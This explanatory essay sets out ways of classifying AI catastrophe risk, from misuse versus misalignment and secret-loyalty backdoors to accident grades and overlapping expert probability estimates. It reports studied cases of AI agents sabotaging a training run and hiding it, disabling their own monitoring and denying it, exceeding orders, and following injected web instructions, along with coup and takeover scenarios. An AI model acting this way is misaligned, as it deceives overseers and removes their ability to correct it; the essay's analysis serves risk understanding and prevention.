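Whether narrow misbehaviour becomes broad also depends on the training. When the user in the examples openly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, the broad misalignment did not appear. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the intent the answers seem to show, not only to their content. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on bad advice in many different fields caused broad misalignment. Learning to cheat on real coding tasks did not, but it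 increased deception and sabotage of oversight.

Developers also look for the two problems in different places. Shah and colleagues treat misalignment as a property of the system, so developers could in principle find it by examining the model alone. Misuse depends on who is asking. The same answer about a virus could help one person make a vaccine and another make a weapon, and examining the model wouldn't show which.

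Ngo's argument therefore applies best to teams that monitor and contain agents, since they have to stop a harmful action whatever its cause. Teams that train models or decide who may use them still need the distinction between misuse and misalignment.

### The misaligned coalition

Ngo's governance argument is that the danger depends more on an actor's size and position than on whether a human or an AI is in charge. For example, he thinks militaries probably build most of the worst bioweapons, although people usually worry about terrorists building them with freely available models. The worry about terrorists is a reason to restrict such models. But a state would have the necessary AI whether or not anyone released it to the public, and open models could help others defend themselves, so someone who worried mainly about states might want more open models.

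Misaligned AI varies in the same way. A misaligned system on one server in the Bahamas is a different threat from one that an AI company has deployed to a million people or one that runs throughout a major military.

Ngo proposes replacing misuse and misalignment with a single category, the "misaligned coalition", which is a group of humans and AIs trying to seize power illegitimately. His examples include terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations. The humans or the AIs might be in charge, or it might be unclear which, but he argues that people working on safeguards usually don't need to find out. He distinguishes coalitions by size instead. People who fear small coalitions worry about AI becoming too widely available, while those who fear large ones worry about its concentration in a few hands. He suspects that Democrats will lean towards worrying about wide availability and Republicans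 about concentration, and hopes that a shared category will keep AI safety from splitting along party lines.

The idea fits the case of the system that recruits a criminal. A security team could cut off the system's access and call the police without first working out which of them came up with the plan. *AI-enabled coups* supports this, since it describes human coups and AI takeovers as having similar threat models. It lists safeguards that help with both: audits of models' actual goals, openness about their capabilities, monitoring for suspicious behaviour, and security that keeps insiders from tampering with training.

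But the bioweapons example compares two groups of humans. It shows that the actor's size is worth recording alongside who leads, not that leadership is unimportant. Leadership could affect how bad the result is. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* (2026) compares a system that secretly serves a chief executive with one whose only goal is to make paperclips. The loyal system needs the executive alive, and he presumably cares about his family and would refuse to sanction some things. These limits, which the paperclip system lacks, would rule out killing everyone.

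People who disagree about leadership can also reach opposite conclusions about priorities. *AI-enabled coups* argues that one person taking over the world might be even worse than an AI takeover. A commenter argued that if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad, the case for preventing coups would be weak, because a human takeover might end the race that makes an AI takeover likely. The reply was that specific measures matter more than this general trade-off, and that governments worried about coups might insist on audits that also catch misaligned systems. Anyone who classified both outcomes as the work of "misaligned coalitions" would have to separate them again to have this debate.

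The definition also leaves out some catastrophes. Bob buys his system legally and doesn't try to seize anything. A terrorist may want to kill people without wanting to rule them, even though Ngo lists terrorist groups as an example. Betley and colleagues describe the misbehaviour in their experiments as diffuse and not directed at any goal, so such a model could give dangerous advice to millions of people without any coalition seeking power. "Illegitimate" raises the same political difficulty as "misuse", since the leaders of a coup may sincerely claim to be saving the constitution.

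### Four hard cases

Anyone who keeps the distinction can settle many mixed cases by asking whether the same catastrophe would have followed if the AI system had done exactly what the person behind it wanted. If so, the person's aim explains the catastrophe, and the case is misuse. If not, the catastrophe happened because the system did something the person didn't want. That points to misalignment, or to a mistake if the system only lacked information.

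#### An agent that obeys a harmful order and exceeds it

In the hypothetical blackout, the manager wanted to stop a rival's plant for a week. If the agent had done only that, the rival would have lost some money and probably nobody would have died. The manager's order was misuse, but the deaths should be classified as misalignment because the agent went beyond what the manager wanted.

Shah and colleagues' more precise definition gives the same answer. They call a harmful output misaligned if the reason for it was present in the model or its training, where someone could in principle have found it. The safety tests that the company skipped would have revealed the agent's tendency to overreach, so the harmful output counts as misaligned. If the agent had disabled only the plant, and nobody had told it that a hospital depended on the plant for oxygen, the reason for any deaths would lie in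 the agent's surroundings. Shah and colleagues would call that case a mistake.

The wording of the order also affects the classification. If the manager had written "by any means necessary", breaking into the grid would have been within his instructions, and the case would be closer to misuse. Anyone classifying the case therefore needs the order itself as well as a record of what the agent did. The order also matters for prevention, because a monitor that read it could have stopped the agent before it acted, whereas an established chemicals firm would probably have passed a customer check.

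#### A model secretly trained to serve one person

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) defines a model as secretly loyal if somebody has intentionally made it advance a particular actor's interests without the knowledge of its users, operators or auditors. Such a model might take one fixed action when it sees a password, or it might look for opportunities in every conversation and use its own judgment. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes models that scheme for an attacker without a trigger as the most severe long-term threat of this kind, because scheming is so hard to detect.

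Simple versions of such models already exist. The research agenda describes an experiment by Lamerton and Roger (2026), who trained small open models to favour someone under specific conditions. At realistic levels of access, auditors who could only question the models and observe their answers failed to tell the models from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly about the loyalty never revealed it, even when the auditors knew its general form.

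The case fits Shah and colleagues' definitions of both misuse and misalignment. Their longer definition of misuse includes a person who modifies a system to cause harm against the developer's intent. Once in use, the model also knowingly acts against the developer's intent, which makes it misaligned. By the test above, the case is misuse because the model does what the person who trained it wanted.

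*How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* offers a clearer way to describe the case. It records separately where a hidden aim came from and what the aim is, because different safeguards depend on each:

- If somebody planted the aim, developers can control who has access to the training process and require several people to approve changes. Logs and altered data may identify the culprit, and the prospect of prison may deter others. None of this would help if the aim emerged from training by accident.
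- If the aim is loyalty to a person, auditors can work through a fairly short list of people whom the model might serve. They can also pretend to be each of them and see how the model responds. An accidental goal could be almost anything, so auditors would have no such list.

Someone who plants a secret loyalty in a model can also choose when to do it. According to *Secretly Loyal AIs* (2025), an attacker would gain little from making a weak model loyal, so they would wait for one that could stage a coup, persuade people better than any human could, or pass the loyalty on to its successors. In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Kwon (2026) describes scenarios in which loyal systems take over AI research and tamper with the training of later models until they can seize power for the person they serve.

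A model can also become loyal to someone without anyone intending it. In July 2025, xAI's model Grok 4 was consulting Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company said this was unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its origin. If that explanation is right, the case is misalignment, although a model deliberately trained to defer to Musk might behave the same way. If an executive discovered an accidental loyalty and quietly exploited it, the case would become misuse from then on.

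The culprit might also be an AI. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (Davidson, 2026) lists foreign powers, company insiders and a misaligned AI system as possible attackers on training data, and allows for combinations of these. If such a system planted the loyalty for its own ends, the case would be entirely one of misalignment. The threat of prison would not deter the system, but access controls could still keep it away from the training data.

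An attacker may also change a model in ways they did not intend. Someone who corrupted a model's training so that it wrote insecure code might also make it hostile in many other ways, as in Betley and colleagues' experiments. The insecure code would count as misuse and the unplanned hostility as misalignment.

#### A would-be dictator whose AI does not obey

In a 2023 comment on Krueger's post *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rob Bensinger describes someone who tries to become a dictator with the help of AI but fails to align it, and the AI causes a catastrophe that nobody wanted. Bensinger classes this as an accident, because a person's goal for the AI doesn't matter if that person is "completely unable to achieve that goal". He expects such a case to unfold and end much like other accidents. His reasoning implies that the case is misalignment rather than misuse.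 The test gives the same result, since an obedient AI would have produced a dictatorship, which is a different catastrophe.

Bensinger is right about the outcome, but the dictator's plans still matter for prevention. They explain why he gave an untested system control of an army and kept away anyone who might have stopped it. Better alignment alone might have left the world with a dictator and an AI that obeyed him, whereas outside oversight of the people in command could have prevented both catastrophes.

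It is unclear how much the risk of such a failure would deter plotters. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* acknowledges that an attacker who doubts the AI will stay loyal has a reason to hold back. But it suggests that many would accept a 90% chance of an AI takeover in return for a 10% chance of commanding a loyal superintelligence.

The case can also be hard to recognise while it is happening. A discussion under *AI-enabled coups* imagines AI systems that let a human leader believe he is in charge because he is useful in international politics, but that would almost certainly displace him later. For years this would look like a human dictatorship. Someone who waited to see who ended up in control would classify it as an AI takeover, but too late for the classification to be useful.

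Secret disobedience is more worrying than open refusal, even if the model's objection is reasonable. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had undermined a training experiment it objected to. The model replaced part of the intended change with zeros, let the run appear successful, and disclosed this only when researchers asked directly. The researchers could not have relied on that model to run a safety experiment either.

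#### An agent deceived by an outsider

Suppose an AI agent schedules maintenance for a power company. It reads a web page in which an outsider has hidden an instruction to shut down a substation, mistakes it for a legitimate request and carries it out. The company wanted no harm, and the agent did not know it was causing any. But the outsider got the result they intended, so the case is misuse.

Shah and colleagues' definition has to be read broadly to cover this case, because it refers to "the user" and the outsider doesn't have an account. They discuss "prompt injection", the general name for such attacks, under misuse, but their example is an instruction that tells a model to ignore its developer's earlier instructions. A sorter has to count as a user anyone whose instructions the system carries out. Otherwise the case would look like a mistake by the agent, and the record would omit the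 attacker.

Vetting customers would not help here, since the customer is the victim. One defence that Shah and colleagues describe is to train models to prioritise some sources of instructions over others. The power company could also require a person to approve every shutdown.

The case would be misalignment as well as misuse if the agent had recognised that the instruction came from a stranger and followed it anyway because doing so served some other goal. If another AI system had written the hidden text to pursue its own ends, the attack would be misalignment on that system's part, but the agent that read the text would still only have been deceived. The power company would need the same defences whether a person or an AI had written the text.

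## Placing accidents, mistakes and negligence

An AI catastrophe could happen even if the developer and the users meant well and the AI system was not working against anyone. The everyday word for such an event is "accident". Some people use it for any harm that nobody intended, while others take it to mean that nobody is to blame.

### The dispute over "accident"

In January 2023 the AI researcher David Krueger asked others to stop dividing existential risk into accidents and misuse. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, he predicts that companies will deploy AI recklessly or negligently unless regulation stops them, as he expects with any technology that can seriously harm outsiders. Calling a resulting disaster an "accident" makes the harm sound unpredictable, when in his view the risk was obvious and people did not take it seriously enough. He does not think developers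 are excused because they failed to predict the particular fault. "Misuse" doesn't fit either, because almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger thinks most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

Several readers understood "accident" differently from Krueger. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, replied under Krueger's post that he associates the word with a "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated", because that is how industrial accidents usually happen. Rohin Shah, who later led Google DeepMind's framework, gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes within five months. People call the crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To Shah, "structural" sounds more like an excuse, since it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. He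 agreed that "accident" suggests blamelessness when the harm doesn't come from a company's product.

Krueger called this a good point but still thought that "structural" was often the more accurate description. He worried that people would conclude that developers only need to be more careful, when the incentives push them towards less caution.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, wanted to keep the word "accident" as a short name for a catastrophe that the people who switched on the system did not want. When he tells newcomers that AI might kill everyone, many assume he means that somebody would use it to do so, however often he corrects them. *Proposal*, a post from the same year, recommends "accident risk" for the same reason, since it brings to mind car crashes and factory machinery. It adds that society doesn't let people run dangerous machinery merely because an expert has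 a brilliant safety plan or the owner has good intentions. One commenter there objected that a hostile superintelligence would be more like an enemy in a war, even if an accident had created it.

Krueger replied to Byrnes that people should spell out what they mean. He also wrote that "a known side-effect is not an accident". He accepted that Amodei and colleagues were probably right to use the distinction in their 2016 paper, because it was a simple way to show that AI can do harm without a malicious user. But he expected that people who hear about accidents, with no mention of incentives, will imagine either a science-fiction machine that wakes up and rebels or a routine software fault.

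Another commenter, Olivier Coutu, wrote that road-safety specialists are giving up the word "accident" because it suggests that nobody is at fault. Byrnes replied that the official inquiry into the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island had "accident" in its name and still assigned plenty of blame. Both can be right, so a framework that uses "accident" should define the term.

Rob Bensinger objected to "accident" because it sounds too minor for the end of the world, but he saw problems with "recklessness" when a commenter suggested it instead. He replied that researchers who don't feel reckless at work would assume the risk had nothing to do with them. He also feared that people would start arguing about developers' psychology instead of studying the AI.

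Much of this disagreement was about a word, but Byrnes also described a case that raised a substantive problem. Two countries each order their AI systems to win a war, and the systems wipe out humanity in the crossfire. The systems did what their designers wanted, yet neither country wanted extinction. Byrnes counted this as neither an accident nor misuse, and agreed that the two categories make a poor dichotomy for existential risk. Krueger added a note to his post saying that he objected mainly to the pairing, and less to either word.

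### Five grades of fault

A commenter under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* proposed borrowing five grades from the law: intent, oblique intent, recklessness, negligence and accident.

An invented case shows how they differ. A company sells an AI system that sets the chlorine dose at several hundred waterworks. Some towns have an old type of pump that releases far more chlorine than the system orders, and nobody has told the system which towns those are. Thousands of people die. The grade depends on what the company's chief executive wanted and knew:

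| Grade | State of mind | The waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wants the harm | The executive wants to poison people and withholds the information about the pumps for that purpose |
| Oblique intent | Wants something else, but knows the harm will follow | The executive only wants the revenue, but knows that people in those towns are virtually certain to die |
| Recklessness | Knows that the harm may follow | The executive has seen tests that put the chance of a fatal overdose at one in ten, and sells the system anyway |
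| Negligence | Doesn't know, but should | The executive never asks about old pumps, which any competent supplier would have checked |
| Accident | Doesn't know, and nobody could expect otherwise | The company checked every pump, but a hidden manufacturing fault made some of them behave like the old type |

The commenter's list matches criminal law fairly well, although the legal tests are narrower than the comment's short definitions. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1962), which has influenced the criminal law of many US states, has four grades: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. "Knowledge" is the closest to oblique intent, and it requires the person to have been practically certain of the result. English courts apply a similar test. Under the House of Lords' decision in *R v Woollin* (1998), a defendant who did not aim to kill or seriously injure anyone can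 be convicted of murder only if they realised that death or serious injury was virtually certain. A side effect that the executive thought merely likely would therefore count as recklessness at most.

For recklessness, the *Model Penal Code* also requires the risk to be substantial and unjustifiable. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation knows the patient may die, but isn't reckless if the operation is the patient's best chance. An AI developer could similarly argue that the prospect of curing diseases justified a small risk of catastrophe. The developers Krueger has in mind, who accept the risk for their own benefit, would find that argument harder to make.

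Negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have noticed, and industry custom does not decide that. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges that sank in a storm, even though working radio receivers, which would have warned the crews, were not yet in general use in the trade. By the same reasoning, a developer racing its competitors could not excuse a missing safety test just by showing that they had skipped it too.

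An accident in this sense involves no fault, so the *Model Penal Code* has no grade of culpability for it. The company might still have to pay, because in many countries the maker of a defective product is liable even if it took reasonable care.

The grades give Krueger's cases their own place, since most would count as recklessness or negligence. They work less well for an organisation than for one person, because an engineer at the waterworks company might have known the test results while the executive did not. They also help forecasters little, since forecasters can't know the state of mind of whoever will run an AI company in five years. A commenter under Krueger's post called the line between accident and negligence "always a bit political", because it depends on who would deserve blame in hypothetical worlds.

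The grades also don't identify the technical fault. In four of the five versions, giving the system correct information about the pumps would have saved the same lives. In the fifth, the executive wanted the deaths and would have prevented this correction.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic reasons

Shah and colleagues leave human fault aside when they separate misalignment from mistakes. They ask where the reason for the harmful output lay.

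An *intrinsic reason* is a factor that the AI system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training. A factor counts as intrinsic even if the system can't put it into words, as long as researchers could train a probe (a small program that reads information from a model's internal activity) to detect it. An *extrinsic reason* lies in the system's surroundings. For example, an AI system makes a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and hasn't mentioned it.

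Harm for intrinsic reasons that the designers would not endorse is misalignment. Shah and colleagues distinguish two sources of it, incorrect inputs to training and flaws in the model's own "cognition", though they say that the two may be hard to separate:

- A lending system disproportionately rejects applicants from minority groups. The intrinsic reason could be a part of the model that changes its evaluation according to the applicant's group.
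- An assistant praises an argument when the user likes it and criticises it when the user doesn't. People who rated its answers during training may have preferred those that matched their own views.
- A trading system earns rewards for profits and is penalised only when someone catches it trading on inside information. It may come to "honestly believe" that its trades are legitimate.

The trading system's fraud meets this definition even if the system does not identify its conduct as wrong, because the fraud results from its training.

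A mistake is harm that the system did not know it was causing. Shah and colleagues add that the harm must come from a fairly short sequence of outputs, during which the surroundings stay roughly the same, and that the user must not have wanted the harm. The first condition separates mistakes from structural risks, and the second separates them from misuse. Their present-day example is an AI system that took a sarcastic remark for serious advice and suggested adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick.

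The distinction determines whether questioning or inspecting a model could reveal the problem. If a model proposes a plan with a harmful side effect that it knows about, an overseer can ask it to describe the main side effects. The model either answers honestly or hides the effect, and hiding it would leave a trace in its internal activity that a good enough method could find. Neither approach works if the model doesn't know about the effect. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that designs a new compound with unexpectedly destructive properties, which even an honest answer would not have revealed.

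They attribute mistakes to a lack of information or capability, but their own examples show that mistakes can be hard to distinguish from misalignment. Missing information about a funeral is clearly outside the model. In the glue case, the system had read the remark, and a more capable system would have recognised the joke, so the fault was partly in the model. If a probe had shown that the model recognised the sarcasm and gave the advice anyway, the same recipe would count as misalignment.

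The lending case could move in the other direction. Suppose a lender's records omit rent payments, and reliable tenants from a minority group are less likely to have any other credit history. The system would reject many of them even if no part of it responded to their group membership. The rejections would result largely from the lender's failure to collect rent data, so the case would look more like a mistake, although the rejected applicants would notice no difference.

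Readers also have to remember whose mistake is meant. If an engineer mistypes a sign in the training code, a model may earn rewards for the answers that people like least. Most people would call the typo a mistake, but in Shah and colleagues' terms the model's behaviour is misalignment, because the wrong reward is part of its training. The waterworks system, in contrast, made a mistake in all five versions of the story because it lacked the information about the pumps, whatever the degree of human fault, from murder to bad luck.

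Two recent incidents are harder to classify. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its AI agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one had then falsely denied it. Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, so they evidently knew the safeguards were there. That points to an intrinsic reason, such as a tendency to stretch an instruction to finish a task. The classification would be the same if this were "benign" over-persistence, as OpenAI suggested it could be, because an intrinsic reason need not be hostile.

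But the classification depends on why the agents acted as they did, and OpenAI says it does not yet have a "satisfying explanation". If the instructions were ambiguous and nothing the agents had learned or read indicated how much the alerts mattered, part of the reason was extrinsic. The denial is also hard to classify. If the agent still had a record of its action, it could have known its answer was false. If that record had dropped out of the text it could read during a long task, the denial might have been a mistake.

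OpenAI doesn't need to settle this before it publishes a case. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, presents its first six reports as "unexpected or concerning model behavior". That description could include what Shah and colleagues call mistakes, so a count of OpenAI's "misalignment" reports could include cases that aren't misalignment in DeepMind's sense. The broader category makes sense for a company that wants to warn others early, because a full diagnosis could take months.

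### Organisations, malfunctions and complex systems

Other writers classify accidents by the kind of thing that failed. Shah and colleagues give an example that can be extended to compare these approaches. Medical staff often pass on important information by word of mouth, so an AI system that reads only the digital records may make a poor decision. Suppose thousands of hospitals let the same system order medicines, and many patients die from drugs that their doctors had warned about only in conversation.

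Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside put accidents under "organisational risks", together with weak safety cultures and poor security. An investigator who followed them would ask who had approved the system, whether anyone had audited it, and whether nurses had a way to report problems. This placement exposes negligence best, because it leads the investigator to people who had the authority to prevent the harm. But it has no obvious place for a fault that even an excellent organisation would have missed. It also groups the hospital deaths, which involved no adversary, with model theft, which involves a determined one.

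Bengio and colleagues would call the deaths a malfunction. According to IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses that heading for reliability problems and a possible loss of control. The reliability problems include invented information, faulty code and misleading medical advice. The report found that no combination of current methods eliminates such failures, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Agents could make them worse, because they act with more autonomy and people have less chance to step in before harm is done.

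ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises loss of control as a hypothesised case in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control, and regaining control may be very expensive or impossible. The report puts this in the same category as a chatbot's bad medical advice, although the two events are very different. They belong together on the intent axis because no user wanted either outcome. The term "malfunction" also doesn't imply blame, so using it would have avoided part of the argument between Krueger and his critics.

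The drawback of classing both mistakes and misalignment as "malfunctions" is that progress in AI affects them differently. A more capable hospital system would probably make fewer errors, and Shah and colleagues regard greater capability as a major part of the remedy for mistakes. But greater capability would make a system that was working against its overseers more dangerous. A report that malfunctions have become rarer is therefore hard to interpret unless it separates the two kinds. "Malfunction" is also an odd word for a misaligned system, which might be pursuing its goal very competently.

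The sociologist Charles Perrow attributed some accidents to the design of whole systems. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on Three Mile Island, he identified two properties that are dangerous in combination. In a system with *interactive complexity*, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. In a *tightly coupled* system, one failure causes the next before anyone can intervene. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, an indicator light led the operators to believe it had closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling that the reactor needed. Together, these small problems destroyed the core.

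Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are a natural result of the system's design, not because they are frequent. The hospital deaths as described would not qualify, since one gap in the records caused all of them. They would come closer if the pharmacy's checking software had relied on the same records, an alarm had gone to the wrong ward, and automatic dispensers had delivered the drugs before anyone could compare what they knew.

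This placement protects operators from unfair blame, but it makes the decision to build the system harder to excuse. If accidents are a predictable result of a design, whoever approves the design knows that one may happen, even though nobody can say which. Krueger likewise does not excuse developers for failing to predict the particular fault. Perrow concluded that people should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

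Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" disagree with Perrow. They point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are also complex and fast but have few serious accidents. They credit training, redundancy and a culture in which junior staff can stop an operation. If they are right, Hendrycks and colleagues' placement is more useful, because better organisations could prevent most accidents. But an AI developer could follow all of an auditor's recommendations and still have an accident if Perrow is right.

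### How likely a catastrophic mistake is

Shah and colleagues consider it "relatively implausible" that a mistake by itself could cause severe harm, meaning harm to humanity as a whole. Where people expect attackers, they build defences against someone actively looking for a weakness, and those defences should also stop an AI system that does damage by chance. In settings such as heavy industry, where people mainly fear errors, safety engineering already makes severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. Shah and colleagues expect it to do the same for AI mistakes, as long as people keep applying it.

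They admit that the record looks good partly because they count only severe harm to humanity as a catastrophe. The runway collision at Tenerife killed 583 people, more than ten times the casualty threshold in California's SB 53 but far short of that standard. Someone who uses a lower threshold should therefore expect mistakes to cause a larger share of catastrophes.

The argument about defences also has a gap. A power company's security may keep out a skilled attacker, but an AI agent that runs the grid is already inside and has permission to act. The controls that Shah and colleagues recommend against misaligned systems, such as monitoring and limits on access, could fill this gap, but only if operators kept them in place for systems they had come to trust. Perrow's more basic objection is that safety devices can add complexity and so create new ways for a system to fail.

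Shah and colleagues make two exceptions. One is for research, where an AI system might develop a harmful technology without realising the danger. Their example is "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things, which might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Human scientists have already warned about this. Without that warning, an AI system might have created such organisms as an ordinary scientific advance.

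The other exception is military use, where the stakes are extreme and competition could lead armed forces to deploy AI despite the risks. An officer might know that a system is unreliable but give it control of missiles because an adversary has done the same. If the system then made a mistake, human recklessness and structural pressure would both have contributed to it. Classifying the event only as a mistake would leave out both causes.

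Besides making AI systems more capable, Shah and colleagues suggest three ways to reduce the risk from mistakes:

- Keep AI out of situations in which a few wrong actions could be catastrophic. The leaders of the United States and China have affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- Put a "shield" between the system and the world, which checks every action and blocks unsafe ones. An AI system that cooled data centres worked within safe limits in this way.
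- Deploy in stages, starting where errors do little damage. Developers of self-driving cars follow this approach.

These measures suit one of the two exceptions better than the other. Keeping AI away from nuclear launch decisions is a clear rule, though each country has to trust the others to follow it. Research is harder because a shield can only block dangers that somebody has described in advance. At the waterworks, a sensor that shut off the supply when chlorine rose too high would have been enough. Nobody could have written a similar rule for the AI-designed compound before knowing what it could do.

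## Adding up probabilities when categories overlap

Many of the catastrophes described so far fit more than one category, so a forecaster can't add the categories' probabilities to find the chance of at least one AI catastrophe.

Imagine 100 equally likely versions of the next five years. A catastrophe from misuse happens in ten of them, and a catastrophe from misalignment in eight. Adding these gives 18, but if three of the versions contain both, a catastrophe happens in only 15. The general rule, inclusion-exclusion, is to add the two probabilities and subtract the chance that both events happen:

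P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The two events can both happen because a single catastrophe belongs to both categories, as many sorters would say of the blackout, or because two separate catastrophes, one of each kind, happen in the same five years. Better definitions can remove the first kind of overlap but not the second, which disappears only for something that can happen at most once, such as human extinction.

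With three categories, a forecaster adds the three probabilities, subtracts the chance of each pair, and adds back the chance that all three happen, because the subtraction has cancelled those cases out entirely. For 24 categories the full formula has almost 16.8 million terms, including 276 for the pairs alone. Nobody can estimate them all, but the single probabilities still set limits:

largest single probability ≤ P(at least one) ≤ sum of the probabilities (or 100%, if the sum is larger)

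The total probability of catastrophe equals the largest single probability if the other kinds of catastrophe happen only in futures where the most likely kind also happens. It equals the sum of the probabilities if no two kinds happen in the same future.

### A survey of 24 overlapping risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 such categories of risk, the subdomains of Slattery and colleagues' list of harms. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. The ratings of who is responsible for addressing AI risks, mentioned earlier, come from the same survey.

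For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harms included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or a "total surveillance state". Under "business as usual", companies and governments continue their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. In that scenario, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks and at least 5% for the rest.

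Two of the highest figures were 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities" and 21.0% for "weapons and cyberattacks". "Dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm from AI abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether it results from misuse, misalignment or accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI as a weapon or to make one. Saeri and colleagues write in a footnote that an AI system that helps somebody make a bioweapon "plausibly belongs in both".

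Their appendix, however, describes the 24 categories as "designed to be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive", and explains that the experts needed clearly distinct risks to rate. According to the footnote, Slattery and colleagues had put each risk they found in the literature into the single most relevant category, without treating the categories as exclusive. That rule was good enough for sorting published risks, but the experts had to estimate probabilities. According to MIT FutureTech, the MIT research group behind the study, the survey asked how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" one named risk. The question gave no rule for counting a catastrophe that fits two categories, so an expert who rated both could reasonably have counted the bioweapon in each.

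The chance of at least one of these two catastrophes depends on how often they happen together. If they never happened in the same five years, it would be 21.5% + 21.0% = 42.5%. If they were independent, so that one happening would not change the chance of the other, the chance of avoiding both would be 78.5% × 79.0%, or about 62%, leaving a 38% chance of at least one. If every weapons catastrophe were also a dangerous-capabilities catastrophe, the total would be 21.5%.

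Calculating the total requires the chance of a dangerous-capabilities catastrophe given that a weapons catastrophe happens, which the survey did not measure. If that chance were 80%, for example, the overlap would be 16.8% and the total 25.7%. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) summarised the experts' view as a chance of about 20% that AI will either acquire dangerous abilities to make weapons or do harm on a scale that could cost millions of lives. If the "or" is meant to join the two categories, this figure is correct only if they overlap almost completely. The summary also omits that a purely financial loss could count as a catastrophe.

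A third category makes the figures harder to reconcile. The experts gave misalignment about 17%, and the definition of dangerous capabilities includes harm from misaligned AI systems. Suppose that every weapons catastrophe and every misalignment catastrophe also counted under dangerous capabilities. The probability of at least one of the two could then be no higher than the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. Since weapons catastrophes alone have a probability of 21.0%, the probability of both would be at least 21.0% + 17% − 21.5% = 16.5%. Nearly every future with a misalignment catastrophe would also contain a weapons catastrophe, which few people would believe. Either some of these catastrophes need none of the listed capabilities, or the averages are inconsistent.

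The 24 averages may well be inconsistent with one another, because different groups of experts rated different risks. Only 34 experts rated environmental harm, while 163 rated the lack of transparency in AI systems. Saeri and colleagues also warn that experts may have been especially worried about their own fields, in which case the sum would include that extra worry.

Other categories describe conditions that make harm more likely. "Competitive dynamics", at 16.6%, covers races that lead developers to release unsafe systems, and "governance failure" covers regulation that fails to keep pace with AI. Weak regulation leads to a million deaths only by failing to stop something else, such as a cyberattack, which has its own category. The same catastrophe then belongs in both.

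### What the 24 figures imply

A cautious calculation for the whole list uses 10% for each of the eighteen risks and 5% for each of the other six. The sum, 210%, means that the expected number of headings with at least one catastrophe is 2.1. A single bioweapon attack could account for two of them. If the risks were independent, the chance of avoiding all of them would be 0.9<sup>18</sup> × 0.95<sup>6</sup>, or about 11%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 89%.

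| Assumption | Dangerous capabilities and weapons | All 24 risks |
|---|---|---|
| No two ever happen in the same period | 42.5% | Impossible, since the sum is 210% |
| All are independent | About 38% | About 89% |
| The largest risk contains the others | 21.5% | 21.5% |

If the experts' figures are right, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 is therefore between 21.5% and 100%. Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding from the results that at least one catastrophe is highly probable, because they did not assess that joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. In its press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), MIT Sloan also says that nobody should combine the figures into a single overall one.

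How much safeguards appear to help also depends on the overlap. In a scenario with pragmatic, cost-effective measures against AI risks, the experts put five risks at 11% or 12% and all the others at 5% or more. The lower limit on the total falls from 21.5% to 12%, but if the risks are independent, the total falls only from about 89% to roughly 80%. From the same survey, a government could reach opposite conclusions about whether such measures are enough, depending on how much overlap it assumes.

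### The argument from many routes

People sometimes argue that catastrophe is likely because there are so many independent routes to it. Each may be improbable, but humanity has to avoid them all. If each of *n* independent routes has probability *p*, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Twenty routes at 10% each would give 88%.

The argument fails if the routes share a cause. Suppose that all twenty become possible only if AI progress is extremely rapid, that the chance of this is 20%, and that each route then has a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe. Each route still has an overall probability of 10%. But there is an 80% chance that progress is slower and none of the routes is possible, so the total is about 20% instead of 88%.

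The speed of progress seems to be a shared cause. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, AI experts estimated the chance that by 2100 an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median was 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt, which would raise the risk from many routes to catastrophe at once.

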